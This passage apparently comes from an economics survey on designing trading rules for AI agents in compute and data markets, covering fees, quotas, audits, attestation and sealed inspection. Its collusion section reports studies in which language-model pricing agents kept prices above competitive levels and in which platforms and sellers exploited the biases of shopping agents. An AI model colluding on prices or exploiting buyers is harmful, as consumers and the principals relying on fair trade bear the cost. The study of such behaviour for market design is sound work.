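All these schemes rely on traders paying the fee on bad nights. In *Ready to trade?*, Garrett (2023) studied traders that become able to participate at random times, which they keep private. A firm that was ready last week can pretend to arrive today, so it can wait for a good night before joining.

Suppose the seller has already joined, with the $8.33 fee and a discount factor of 0.9. A buyer that is ready tonight but has no use for the block would pay the fee for nothing, whereas joining tomorrow would avoid the fee and lose nothing. The buyer does best to wait until its value exceeds about $48, and every worthwhile trade before then fails.

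To prevent this, the rule has to reward agents for joining at once. But a reward for joining tomorrow makes waiting tonight more attractive, so tonight's reward must be larger still. The same is true of every later night, so the rewards accumulate. Garrett proved that they use up everything the relationship had contributed. Under conditions close to those of the original theorem, any efficient rule runs a deficit, and the smallest possible deficit equals that of a series of separate one-off trades. In the compute example, that is $16.67 for every night both agents are present.

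The result depends on agents being unable to sign a contract before they arrive. If every firm could join on a fixed opening date, before it had any private information, the broker could collect the fees then and avoid the deficit. This might work on a platform for a known group of data centres, but it could not work in an open market that new agents can enter at any time.

Garrett's argument probably applies more strongly to an agent that can change its identity, although his model has no wallets or false names. In his model, traders that have joined are committed to stay. An agent that can open a new wallet could pay the fee on good nights, drop the wallet on a bad one and return the next night as a newcomer. The threat of losing the relationship would not deter it, since nobody would know that the old partner had come back.

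### The price of a new identity

A market can discourage buyers from dropping their wallets to avoid the fee by making newcomers pay or wait. Suppose the fee is again $8.33 and the discount factor is 0.9. A new wallet has to cost more than the fee, because a buyer that drops its old one tonight can wait for a good night before it returns. A buyer with no use for the block keeps its old wallet only if a new one costs at least about $14.42. It also keeps the old one if dropping it means missing the next two nights, because it would lose $14.25 in expected gains and win back less than $3 by choosing a good night to return. Missing only one night would lose it $7.50, which is less than the fee. However, the waiting period keeps out real newcomers, so the market loses their trades, and an agent can get around it by registering spare wallets in advance.

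In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice for agents that sell services under a reputation. A higher rating and a longer record both attract business. At any moment the agent can continue honestly, or take what clients have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. It gains by cheating if the amount it can take exceeds the value of the future business it would lose plus the cost of starting again. A good reputation can therefore discourage or encourage cheating, because it gives the agent more future business to lose but also more to take from clients.

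They apply the model to ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that gives agents public registries of identity and reputation. Everyone can read an agent's history there, but the agent's owner can still create another identity cheaply. One remedy is a stake, money that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A stake discourages cheating, but it also ties up money, which makes honest business more expensive and can lead an honest agent to put less effort into quality.

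Some evidence suggests that language-model agents value regular partners when identities persist. In the test market of *Diagon* (2026), agents formed reciprocal trading pairs far more often than expected by chance, without being told to. Among agents that posted jobs, those with better payment records also ended up richer. This is only a correlation, and wealthier agents may have found it easier to pay.

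### Quotas on reports

Repeated fees reward honesty with future income. Another method limits how often a trader can claim to be reluctant. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) link many independent decisions and require each agent's reports across them to match the known frequencies of that agent's possible preferences.

In Myerson's example, seller costs of $0 and $80 are equally likely, as are buyer values of $20 and $100, and the price is halfway between the two reports. With a single block, a seller whose cost is $0 earns $15 more on average by claiming it is $80. Suppose the seller instead offers the buyer a hundred blocks at once, each with a separate cost and value. The seller must report a cost of $80 for exactly fifty of them, and the buyer must report a value of $20 for exactly fifty.

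If the seller claims $80 for a block that costs nothing, it has to report $0 for another block that really costs $80. The first block earns $45 on average. The second sells for $10 to a reluctant buyer and $50 to an eager one, so the seller loses $50 on it on average. Together the two blocks lose $5, whereas honest reports would have earned $35. The seller does best by using its fifty high reports on the blocks that really cost the most.

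The quota forces a few false reports. By chance, a seller may have 54 cheap blocks and have to claim $80 for four of them. With a hundred blocks, the quota makes about 4% of each side's reports false. With ten thousand, it is about 0.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in general that the loss due to private information becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the paper in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, but the share of false reports still goes to zero. Cohn (2010) showed in *A note on linked bargaining* that when two parties bargain over many identical goods, the loss can shrink exponentially with the number of goods, much faster than in the original result.

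Quotas have practical advantages over fees. They require no subsidy or credit, and agents don't need to be patient if the trades happen at the same time. Agents also can't defeat quotas by colluding. But the designer has to know the true frequencies, and the decisions have to be independent. If the seller has a hundred cheap blocks tonight because its principal cancelled one large job, the quota forces it to misreport fifty of them. The costs of blocks in one data centre on one night will often be related like this, so quotas are better suited to requests for many unrelated datasets.

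Identity matters again when the trades are sequential, because a seller that has used up its quota of high reports could open a new wallet and get a fresh quota. The market would therefore have to apply the quota to the principal instead of the wallet.

### Collusion among sellers

Repeated trade can also hurt buyers, because the patience and memory that keep a buyer and a seller honest can help rival sellers keep prices high.

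Suppose two sellers each have enough compute to serve every buyer, at a cost of $20 per block, and buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If the sellers compete, the price falls to $20 and the gains average $32 per buyer. If both charge the monopoly price of $60, the gains fall to $24, of which the sellers take $16, or $8 each. A seller that undercuts slightly would get almost the whole $16 once, then nothing if the other responds by competing permanently. Keeping the price high is worth 8/(1 − δ) dollars to each seller, where δ is the discount factor, so neither undercuts if δ is at least one half. Efficient trade between a buyer and a seller needed the same patience, so a designer can't rely on impatience to prevent collusion without also losing efficient trade.

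Sellers don't have to agree on anything, or even communicate, to keep prices high. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper on collusion between language models, reviews experiments in which Q-learners, simple programs that try out prices and repeat those that were profitable, reached prices above the competitive level on their own. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical obstacles for such programs: they often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model can start setting prices from written instructions, so it largely avoids at least the long training.

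Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as sellers in markets with two and three sellers. They found collusive pricing, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market, so adding a third seller does not guarantee competitive prices.

Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than these tests. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, and uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to examine what happens when the agents differ. Differences in patience alone can break the arrangement above. A seller with a discount factor of 0.4 values a continuing half share of the monopoly profit at $13.33 and would rather take the $16 at once. This protection would disappear if many principals used the same model with similar instructions.

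Private costs also make collusion harder. Colluding sellers earn the most if the one with the lowest cost serves each buyer, but each seller has a reason to misstate its cost to the others. Skrzypacz and Toikka note that their condition limits what such a cartel can achieve, just as it limits what a buyer and a seller can achieve.

Collusion can also involve the platform. *Institutional AI* reports work in which a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language-model shopping agents, at consumers' expense. More competition between sellers would not necessarily prevent this, because the platform also gains from the exploitation.

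According to the same review, the stability of collusion among learning programs depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. A platform could therefore let each buyer and seller keep the history of their own trades, which honest repeated trade requires, but hide each seller's quotes from its rivals. A seller that lost a sale would then find it harder to tell whether a rival had undercut it or the buyer had no use for the block.

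## Verifying what agents report about their values

Repeated dealing gives agents a reason to report their values honestly, but it does not verify their reports. If a market could verify them, even strangers meeting once might trade efficiently, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that nobody can tell a false report from a true one. A market might verify delivery of the compute, the seller's cost of running the machines, or the block's value to each side. Only cost and value matter for the theorem, and they are much harder to verify than delivery.

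### What leaves a trace

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can prove which program it runs and keep that program's data hidden. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, with a key from its manufacturer. A buyer can then check remotely that its job is running on the promised chip and software. A cryptographic proof of computation shows that a given program produced a given output, but for a large job, making the proof usually takes far more work than the job itself. Rerunning a few randomly chosen steps and comparing the results takes less work.

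These tools protect buyers from fraud, but they don't weaken the theorem, which already assumes that the seller delivers exactly what it sold.

Running costs can also be measured. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) describes trading rules under which an agent's payment depends on both its report and how it is observed to carry out the job. For compute, a power meter can show that a night's work used 100 kilowatt-hours, which costs $10 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if the seller reports a cost of $60, the other $50 is what the machines could have earned elsewhere, which the meter can't measure. A utilisation log shows whether the machines are usually busy, but not what their work is worth, and an owner can fill idle hours with pointless jobs.

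A speed test can catch a seller that overstates its machine's speed but not one that understates it, because a machine can run more slowly than it is able to, but not faster. A seller that wants its costs to look high can therefore run its machine slowly during the test without being caught.

The seller's opportunity cost leaves little evidence because nobody sees what the machines would have done if the seller had kept the block. The buyer's value depends on its principal's plans, what a finished model would earn, and how much a week's delay would hurt. Any revenue arrives months later and also reflects everything else the firm did.

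The best evidence is often an outside offer. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a computer maker that shows its supplier a quote from a competing supplier, which limits what the computer maker is willing to pay. Similarly, a rival bid of $40 for the block shows that the seller gives up at least $40 by selling to anyone else. But the seller could place that bid from a second wallet, so the market would have to confirm that the rival is independent and ready to pay.

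### Traders that can prove their values

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. *Verification Required* (2026) explains that in a disclosure game, the sender can instead back its statements with hard evidence and chooses which facts to reveal.

Suppose every seller in the compute example can prove its cost, and the price is halfway between the cost and the buyer's value. At first the broker assumes that a seller that proves nothing has the average cost of $50. Sellers with costs above $50 then prove them to get a higher price. The remaining silent sellers have an average cost of $25, so the broker lowers its assumption to match, and sellers with costs between $25 and $50 prove theirs too. This continues until the broker treats silence as a cost of zero and every other seller has a reason to prove its cost. Economists call this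 unravelling. It happens in the opposite direction for buyers. Those with low values prove them first, and the broker ends up assuming that a silent buyer has a value of $100.

If traders can prove what they know, the private information that causes the deficit disappears. Koessler and Perez-Richet (2019) proved in *Evidence Reading Mechanisms* that any efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised division of the gains is then possible. Their rule sets the terms of trade using the most sceptical interpretation that fits each trader's evidence. If the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $40, both prove their figures and trade at $60. A seller who offered no evidence would get only $40, which just covers the cost.

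Evidence can be inexact as long as it rules out the traders that would gain by posing as the one presenting it. A $40 seller therefore needs to prove that its cost is at least $40, and an $80 buyer that its value is at most $80. This requirement suits sellers with rival bids but is awkward for a buyer whose value comes from its own project, because the buyer has to prove that the project isn't worth more than it reports.

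Koessler and Perez-Richet's result also covers goods whose quality only the seller knows. In the earlier data example, the seller's cost was c, the data was worth 1.5c to the buyer, and no sale was possible. A seller that can prove its cost is $60 also proves that the data is worth $90 to the buyer, so they can trade at $75. If every seller can do this, all sales go through and the gains average $25. However, it is hard to prove the quality of data without giving the data away.

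Even with verification, how the gains are divided depends on the prices. The traders share the gains equally at midpoint prices, but a broker that sees proof of the buyer's value and the seller's cost can charge the buyer that full value, pay the seller only that cost and keep the entire $16.67. Trade is still efficient, and no trader loses by taking part, but the traders would have been better off with a posted price.

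Unravelling also requires the broker to know that everyone has evidence. Suppose a seller with a cost of $60 has no records and meets an $80 buyer. If the broker treats silence as a cost of zero, it offers $40, the seller refuses, and the two lose a $20 gain from trade. If the broker instead treats silence as a cost of $60, a $20 seller can hide its records and sell for $70 instead of $50. New firms and new agents are the least likely to have records, so the sellers excluded by a sceptical broker would mostly be newcomers.

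### Disclosing part of the truth

When the seller sets the price, a buyer has to be careful about how much it proves about its value. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) found that consumers facing a monopolist gain from disclosure only if they can disclose part of what they know.

If a dataset costs nothing to copy and buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the seller charges $50 without disclosure. A buyer that proves its exact value of $40 gets a price of $40 and gains nothing. If buyers can prove upper limits instead, a buyer with a value between $25 and $50 proves only that its value is at most $50, one with a value between $12.50 and $25 proves only that its value is at most $25, and so on. The seller's best price is then $25 for the first group and $12.50 for the second. Buyers with values above $50 have nothing useful to prove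 and still pay $50.

Every buyer now gets the data. Buyers gain $16.67 on average, up from $12.50, and the seller gains $33.33, up from $25, so together they gain the full $50.

Mao and colleagues let the buyer and seller take turns revealing information before the seller names a price. They proved that if the traders reach a point after finitely many rounds where further talk would not help, trade is efficient. Otherwise, trade becomes more efficient the longer they talk. When the buyer has only two possible values, two rounds are always enough.

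Documents alone can't produce this result. Suppose the seller has no costs, and 80 buyers are evenly divided between values of $20 and $100. The seller charges $100, and the $20 buyers get nothing. But if 10 of the $100 buyers are grouped with the 40 low-value ones, the seller earns $1,000 from that group whether it charges $20 or $100. If it chooses $20, everyone trades. Every $100 buyer would like to join the group that pays $20, so something other than the buyer has to decide who joins. Mao and colleagues assume that traders agree on how to decide this before they learn their values, and then report the result truthfully.

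Agents might also fail to use what they learn. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested language models given different amounts of information. In the trading tests, full disclosure raised the gains realised by GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 but lowered those realised by GPT-6 Sol. Removing private information removes the obstacle to efficient trade that the theorem identifies, but agents still have to agree on a price.

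### When a check catches only some lies

Most checks are too coarse to prove a value exactly. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose possible lies depend on their true type, and worked out when a designer can still consider only rules under which agents report truthfully. As Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) restate the condition in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, if type A can pass as type B and B can pass as type C, then A must also be able to pass as C.

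Suppose a check catches all lies of more than $10 and no others. A seller whose true value is $40 can pass as a $50 seller, and a $50 seller can pass as a $60 seller, but the $40 seller can't pass as a $60 one. The condition therefore fails, which changes what the market can achieve.

If the broker insists on honest reports, the check does not reduce the $16.67 subsidy that efficient trade needs. The proof of the theorem compares traders whose values are almost the same, and the check does not catch a trader who reports a value that close to its own.

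The broker can instead expect every seller to exaggerate by the full $10 and subtract that amount from each report. A seller with a cost of $40 then reports $50. The check would expose a seller with a cost of $39 who reported $50, so that report proves a cost of at least $40. Buyers understate their values by $10, the broker adds the $10 back, and every worthwhile trade happens without a subsidy. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, showed more generally that partial verification may make efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible, and they did not limit themselves to truthful rules.

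The broker has to know exactly how large a lie the check can miss. If it subtracts $10 from each seller's report but sellers can overstate their costs by $15 without being caught, a seller whose cost is $40 reports $55, the broker treats its cost as $45, and shading returns.

Other tests catch any lie with some probability. Ball and Kattwinkel study a seller that tests a buyer's claim about its value. An honest buyer always passes, but the buyer can also fail on purpose, as a good pianist can play badly. The only penalty for failing is losing the trade, because the buyer can walk away. In their main case, larger lies are easier to catch, and a lie of x dollars passes with probability e^(−λx), where λ measures the test's precision. An honest buyer with value v then needs an expected payoff of at least

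U(v) = ∫₀ᵛ e^(−λ(v − x)) q(x) dx,

where q(x) is the chance that a buyer reporting x gets the good. Without a test, λ is zero and this is the formula from the proof of the theorem. As the test improves, the buyer's virtual value rises towards its true value.

In the compute example, testing both sides this way makes efficient trade possible through a broker that breaks even on average, provided λ is at least about 0.035. At that value, a $1 lie fails about 3.5% of the time and a $20 lie about half the time. A buyer who values the compute at $80 then needs an expected payoff of about $15 to stay honest, compared with $32 without the test. The test can be weak, but it must have some chance of catching even small lies, and an honest trader must never fail it. A log that records a firm's costs only to the nearest $10 does not meet the first requirement.

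### Knowing the gain but not the values

A broker with a good estimate of the gain from a trade may not need to verify either side's reported value. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much a designer must know to achieve efficiency, dominant-strategy honesty and ex post participation without a subsidy. With two parties, it is enough to know that any gain lies between some amount and twice that amount.

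For example, suppose the broker knows that a buyer and seller either have nothing to gain from trading or would together gain between $20 and $40. It can charge the buyer the seller's reported cost plus $20 and pay the seller the buyer's reported value minus $20. With a value of $70 and a cost of $40, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $50 and the broker keeps $10. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason as under VCG. The broker breaks even when the gain is $40 and has money left when the gain is smaller. But it would have to know the exact gain to make the buyer's payment always equal what the seller receives.

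In the compute example, the gain can be anything up to $100, so the broker would need fresh information about each pair. If it wrongly applied the $20 to $40 rule to a pair with $60 to gain, it would lose $20. It would also block any trade with a gain below $20.

### Auditing the compute market

If checking is expensive, the market can audit some reports and fine the agents that lied. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer facing an honest seller gains at most $8.33 by understating its value. If audits always reveal the truth, auditing one report in ten therefore deters every lie when the fine is above $83.33.

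This figure assumes that the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost. If a buyer with a value of $100 learns that the seller's cost is zero, it can report a value of almost zero and save nearly $50. Deterring this at the same audit rate would require a fine of $500.

Efficient trade yields $2.60 more per meeting than the second-best rule. If the broker audits both reports in one meeting out of ten, the two checks together must cost less than about $26 to be worthwhile. If the alternative is a $50 posted price, which loses $4.17 per meeting, the limit rises to about $42. For data worth at most ten cents, both limits are a thousand times smaller, so only an automatic check costing a few cents or less would be worthwhile.

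The broker also has to pay for the audits. A flat fee would drive away traders with little to gain, so the broker would do better to take a small share of the gain from each trade.

Some reports need less auditing than others. A buyer gains nothing by falsely reporting $100, and a report close to zero rarely leads to a trade. The table shows the most a buyer could gain from each false report and the audit rate that would deter it if the fine were $83.33.

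| Buyer's report | Largest gain from lying | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.00 | 1.2% |
| $50 | $6.25 | 7.5% |
| $67 | $8.33 | 10.0% |
| $90 | $4.25 | 5.1% |
| $100 | $0 | 0% |

The audit rate averages 5% over all honest reports, half the rate that uniform audits need. At 5%, each pair of checks could cost up to about $52.

Other mechanisms with costly verification also check the claims that bring an advantage. In *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification*, agents that report small budgets get more cash and lower prices, and the designer inspects them at random. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) consider a designer that has its own information about an agent and uses no payments. If that information is unfavourable, the agent can appeal, and every appeal triggers a check. A compute market could similarly accept reported costs close to the going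 rental price and check only the sellers that claim more.

An operator may not have enough equipment to check every agent. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) considers a designer with too few GPS loggers for all its agents. If agents know in advance who has no logger, those agents can lie without being caught. The operator should therefore choose whom to check after it receives the reports, if the evidence still exists by then.

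Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly find against 5% of the honest traders they audit, then with a one-in-ten audit and an $83.33 fine, an honest trader expects to lose about 42 cents per meeting. Buyers with values below about $13 and sellers with costs above about $87 expect to gain less than that from trading, so they stay away. Rarer audits with larger fines don't help, because the expected fine has to stay the same to deter lies. Mistakes are likely when an agent has only estimated its principal's value, because an honest error can look just like a lie.

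The arithmetic also assumes that an audit can find evidence of the buyer's value. If the value exists only in the plans of the buyer's principal, the auditor can't show that the report was false, so a larger fine won't help.

### Agents that cannot pay the fine

With large enough fines, rare audits would be almost as good as checking every report. A fine of $8,333 would let the broker audit one meeting in a thousand and spend up to $2,600 on each audit. But an agent may have only a few dollars in its wallet, and its owner can abandon the agent after it fails an audit. So unless the market can make the owner pay, the largest fine it can rely on is the deposit it collects beforehand.

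With a uniform audit rate, the two checks can cost at most about 31% of the deposit. If agents can put up only $40, the broker has to audit about 21% of meetings, and each audit can cost no more than $12.50. If deposits are below $8.33 and the fine is the only penalty, even auditing every meeting would not deter a buyer with a value of $100 from misreporting it.

The broker can remove the gain from lying without taking a deposit if it audits one meeting in four and cancels the trade when it finds a lie. Under the midpoint rule, the best lie raises any buyer's expected gain by a third. With the audits, a liar keeps on average only three-quarters of that larger gain, which equals the honest gain. The same audit rate works for every buyer and seller, however much they have to gain. The two checks together must cost less than about $10.40.

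The broker can cancel a trade only before the seller delivers. This is a problem for compute, because evidence about the seller's cost may appear only during the night, when a more urgent job either arrives or doesn't. Once the buyer has used the block, the broker can't undo the trade and again needs a deposit.

### What an agent's instructions prove

Attestation can show which processor ran a job, and if a buying agent runs in a trusted execution environment, it can also prove to the seller which program the agent is using and that the agent's limit is $61.67. Attestation can't prove that the block is worth no more than $61.67 to the agent's principal, who may have shaded the limit before the agent started. Checks on messages have the same weakness. Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message against the protocol's rules before passing it on and can block offers that break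 them, but a shaded offer usually follows the rules.

Proof of instructions can even make shading more profitable. Suppose a seller with a cost of $20 would normally ask $60, so a buyer who values the item at $80 gains $20. If the buyer's agent proves that it cannot pay more than $25, the seller's best option is to ask $25, and the buyer gains $55. Without proof, the seller could have dismissed the limit as a bluff. Sellers can do the same by proving that their agents cannot accept less than $75. If both sides do this, they cannot trade, even though each has told the truth about its agent.

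An attested agent could calculate the value from its principal's job queue, and that figure would be harder to manipulate than one the principal typed in. But attestation shows only that the program processed certain inputs correctly, and the principal still decides which jobs enter the queue and how urgent they appear.

Xie's model of agents with fixed mandates also shows how verification can reduce losses from mistrust. Each agent has its own imperfect signal of what the good is worth. Proof of the seller's signal can justify a high price, and proof that the seller's agent followed a restrained pricing rule can show that the price isn't exploitative. A buyer pays for either proof only if the result could change its decision. The seller has no private cost in this model, so it does not show a way around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

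In one example, scaled to dollars, the good has a 30% chance of being worth $300 and is otherwise worth $100. The seller's signal is right 65% of the time and the buyer's 90%. Without proof, the seller lets its agent price freely, and the buyer insists on keeping at least 25% of the estimated value. When the seller can prove that its agent follows a restrained rule, it chooses that rule, and the buyer lowers its demand to 5%. The seller's payoff rises from $85 to $110, so it adopts the proof if the proof costs less than about $24.

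The example depends on an assumption about trust. Restraint benefits the seller partly by protecting future business, and Xie assumes that the seller gets 20% of this benefit without proof and all of it with proof. These figures do not come from observed markets. Xie also assumes that the seller's identity lasts.

Xie also finds that sellers may provide too little proof or too much. They provide too little when the main benefit of proof is that buyers spend less on inspections, because sellers don't receive those savings. They may provide too much when proof of their signals persuades buyers to pay more for something they would have bought anyway. That proof costs money and raises sellers' profits, but it adds nothing to the gains from trade.

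## Sharing information only under agreed conditions

The surest way to prove that data is good is to show it to the buyer. But as Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for free. This paradox would disappear if sellers kept enforceable rights over how others use their information. Arrow doubted that the law could fully provide such rights, because any productive use of information reveals at least part of it.

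A buyer that cannot inspect a dataset before buying it may rely on the average value of similar data in the past. If datasets of one kind are equally likely to be worth $10 or $90 to the buyer, their average value is $50, so it will buy all of them at $40 and none at $60. At $40 it overpays for the datasets worth $10, and at $60 it misses the ones worth $90. Inspecting the data first would prevent both mistakes.

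### Agents that inspect and forget

A principal can send an AI agent to inspect a dataset and have a program erase the agent's memory afterward, whereas a human buyer can't promise to forget the data. Both sides first check the attestation of a trusted execution environment to confirm that it runs the agreed program. The seller then loads the data, and the buyer loads its agent and a budget. The buyer's agent reads all of the data, estimates its value and makes an offer. If the seller's agent accepts, the program releases the data to the buyer and the money to the seller at the same time. Otherwise it deletes the data, the messages and the agent's memory, and the buyer's principal learns only that there was no deal.

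In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested inspection before purchase in the Information Bazaar, a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with quotes, each with a price and the complete passage. Software narrowed the quotes to three, and a language model chose which to buy. The simulation erased the rejected passages, so the agent could use only what it had bought to answer the question or ask a follow-up.

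In some runs, the models saw only the titles of the paper and section. When they could read the passages, Llama 2 bought only the passage that best answered the question 18% more often, GPT-4 17% more often, and GPT-3.5 5% more often. When Llama 2 saw only the titles, its answers stopped improving once it had spent about $50 of the market's play money.

These early models were also unreliable at inspecting information. All three favoured certain positions in the list, and GPT-3.5 tended to buy the same information twice unless the prompt made it simulate a debate first. Because a formula set the sellers' prices, the experiment shows that inspection helps a buyer choose but doesn't test whether it helps a buyer and seller agree on a price.

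Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) added the bargaining and the sealed hardware in *NDAI*, whose title combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement). In their model, only the seller knows how much an invention or dataset is worth, but everyone knows what fraction of that value the seller could earn without the buyer.

Suppose the data is worth $80 to the buyer, and the seller could earn $40 from it without the buyer. Without protection, a buyer that sees the data can use it and pay nothing. The seller expects this and reveals nothing, so it earns $40 and the potential gain of another $40 is lost. In the sealed environment, the seller can reveal everything without risk. The agents divide the $40 gain equally, so the buyer pays $60 and each side is $20 better off. Stephenson and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price if the hardware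 is secure and both agents serve their principals perfectly.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats forgetting as a general move in a game. A player can choose to forget certain things, the other players see it do so, and it can't recover the memory later. In their solution to Arrow's paradox, the buyer deposits the price in escrow before inspecting the data, then either keeps the data and gives up the deposit or forgets the data and gets its money back. The buyer can also require the seller to forget the data after a sale, so the seller can't sell it again.

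Forgetting can also help a seller keep a promise about prices. In one of their examples, scaled to dollars, a seller with no costs meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A seller that remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day, then $60 if the customer bought and $30 if it did not. Customers with values below $60 don't buy on the first day, to avoid the higher price, and the seller earns $45 on average. A seller that forgets the customer overnight charges $50 each day and earns $50 on average. But the total gains from trade fall from $77.50 to $75, because customers with values between $30 and $50 no longer buy. A market designer therefore shouldn't assume that forgetting makes trade more efficient just because a trader would choose it.

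### Agent errors and hardware limits

Stephenson and colleagues call their arrangement robust to agent errors, but their figures support this only when the seller has little use for the data itself. In their model, the buyer's agent aims for exactly the price the seller's agent insists on but misses by a random amount. Any underpayment ends the negotiation, so half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. Overpayments go through, up to the buyer's budget.

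For errors of up to twice the highest intended price in either direction, the buyer's average payoff is

100 × (6 − 11θ)/24 dollars,

where θ is the seller's share of the data's value and that value is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. If the seller could earn nothing alone, θ is one half, and errors cut the buyer's payoff from $25 to $2.08. If the seller could earn half the value alone, θ is three-quarters and the buyer loses $9.38 on average, so it would not send an agent at all. With an equal division of the gains, the buyer profits only if the seller could earn less than one-eleventh of the value alone.

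Smaller errors are easy to manage. If the agent in the $80 example misses its target by at most $2, aiming for $60 gives the buyer an average gain of $9.50, because half of the deals fail. If the agent aims for $62 instead, every deal goes through and the buyer gains an average of $18.

If its hardware is insecure, the environment can safely hold secrets only up to a certain value. Stephenson and colleagues consider splitting the data among five hardware providers so that any three of them could reconstruct it. They assume three providers who colluded to steal it would have a 4.4% chance of being detected, and would each lose $7.5 billion in business if they were. Under these assumptions, stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion would be unprofitable.

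That figure depends on larger conspiracies being disproportionately easy to detect. If each provider's theft were detected independently, with the 0.5% chance assumed for a single provider, the limit would be about $340 million. The limit also applies to the total value of everything that one breach would expose. A million datasets worth $1,000 each would reach $1 billion, although no single sale would look risky.

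Agents must also recognise when disclosure is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to answer a buyer's questions about an invention. A judge model scored how much each answer revealed, from zero to one. The average score was 0.30 when the models were told they were not in a sealed environment, and 0.45 when they were told they were. It rose only to 0.47 after a successful attestation, but fell to 0.09 after a failed one.

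Individual models differed widely from the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much after a successful attestation, while GPT-4o revealed 71% less. All ten models revealed less after a failed one. The models were not actually running in sealed hardware, so the test measures their reaction to the evidence, not the security of any system. The results still suggest that a market should have ordinary software verify the attestation before the seller loads any data. Otherwise, a model might believe a false claim of security or withhold information in a safe environment.

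### What a perfect inspection leaves private

In the NDAI model, once the buyer's agent has read the data, both sides know its value to the buyer and what the seller could earn without a deal, which is all that matters to the price. In most markets, inspection would not reveal this. For example, an agent that reads a delivery firm's route records can learn how accurate and complete they are, but not how much the buyer's principal would earn from them or how many customers the seller would lose by selling them.

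Suppose half of all datasets are worthless to everyone. A good one has a private value to the buyer and a private cost to the seller, each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, as in the compute example. Without inspection, no posted price produces a sale. At $50, every seller of worthless data accepts but only half the sellers of good data do, so a buyer has a one-in-three chance of getting good data. Even a buyer that values good data at $100 would expect about $33 of value for its $50.

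With perfect inspection, buyers refuse the worthless data and can trade for the good data. But both private numbers remain private, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem now applies in full. Inspection solves the larger problem, but as with compute, even the best unsubsidised rule loses $2.60 per encounter over a good dataset.

For example, the data might be worth $70 to the buyer and cost the seller $50. Under the midpoint rule, the buyer's agent bids $55 and the seller's agent asks for $58.33. Because the bid is below the ask, the program deletes the data, and the buyer and seller lose a gain of $20 even though the buyer's agent judged the data correctly.

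The sealed environment deletes any figures the agents share if there is no deal, which protects a trader only from what the other side might do with them afterwards. A buyer's agent that reveals its true value of $70 still risks paying more in the current deal. The sealed program is itself a trading rule, so the theorem applies to it too.

Even in the NDAI model, buyers can bargain strategically by limiting their agent's budget. A buyer that gives its agent only $45 can get data worth $80 for that amount, because the seller would earn just $40 alone. But the buyer loses the chance to buy data worth more than $90, because the owners of that data could earn more than $45 alone. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that sellers could respond by revealing only part of their data, or that both sides could inspect the budget before they bargain.

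### Disclosing only to an agent that does the same

A stronger proposal makes the private values part of the exchange. It builds on games in which players commit to conditional choices, an idea that *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how computer programs could make such commitments. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and cooperates if the two are identical. Neither player can gain by submitting a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and would not cooperate.

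The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies when agents can make only conditional promises about their actions. Françoise Forges studied such promises in games with private information in 2013, and the outcomes still had to give every player a reason to report honestly. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, removed this requirement by letting the programs that make the promises also disclose verifiable private information. Each program reveals its owner's information only if the other program has committed to reveal its own owner's information and to act on both owners' information as agreed.

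They proved that such programs can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. They name the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem as one where the honesty requirement would otherwise rule out efficiency.

In the last example, the programs would disclose the buyer's value of $70 and the seller's cost of $50, then trade at the midpoint of $60. The buyer can't claim a value of $55, because its disclosure has to be true. It could refuse to disclose, but the seller's program would then reveal nothing and refuse to trade. Before it knows the seller's cost, the buyer expects to gain $12.25 by disclosing and nothing by refusing.

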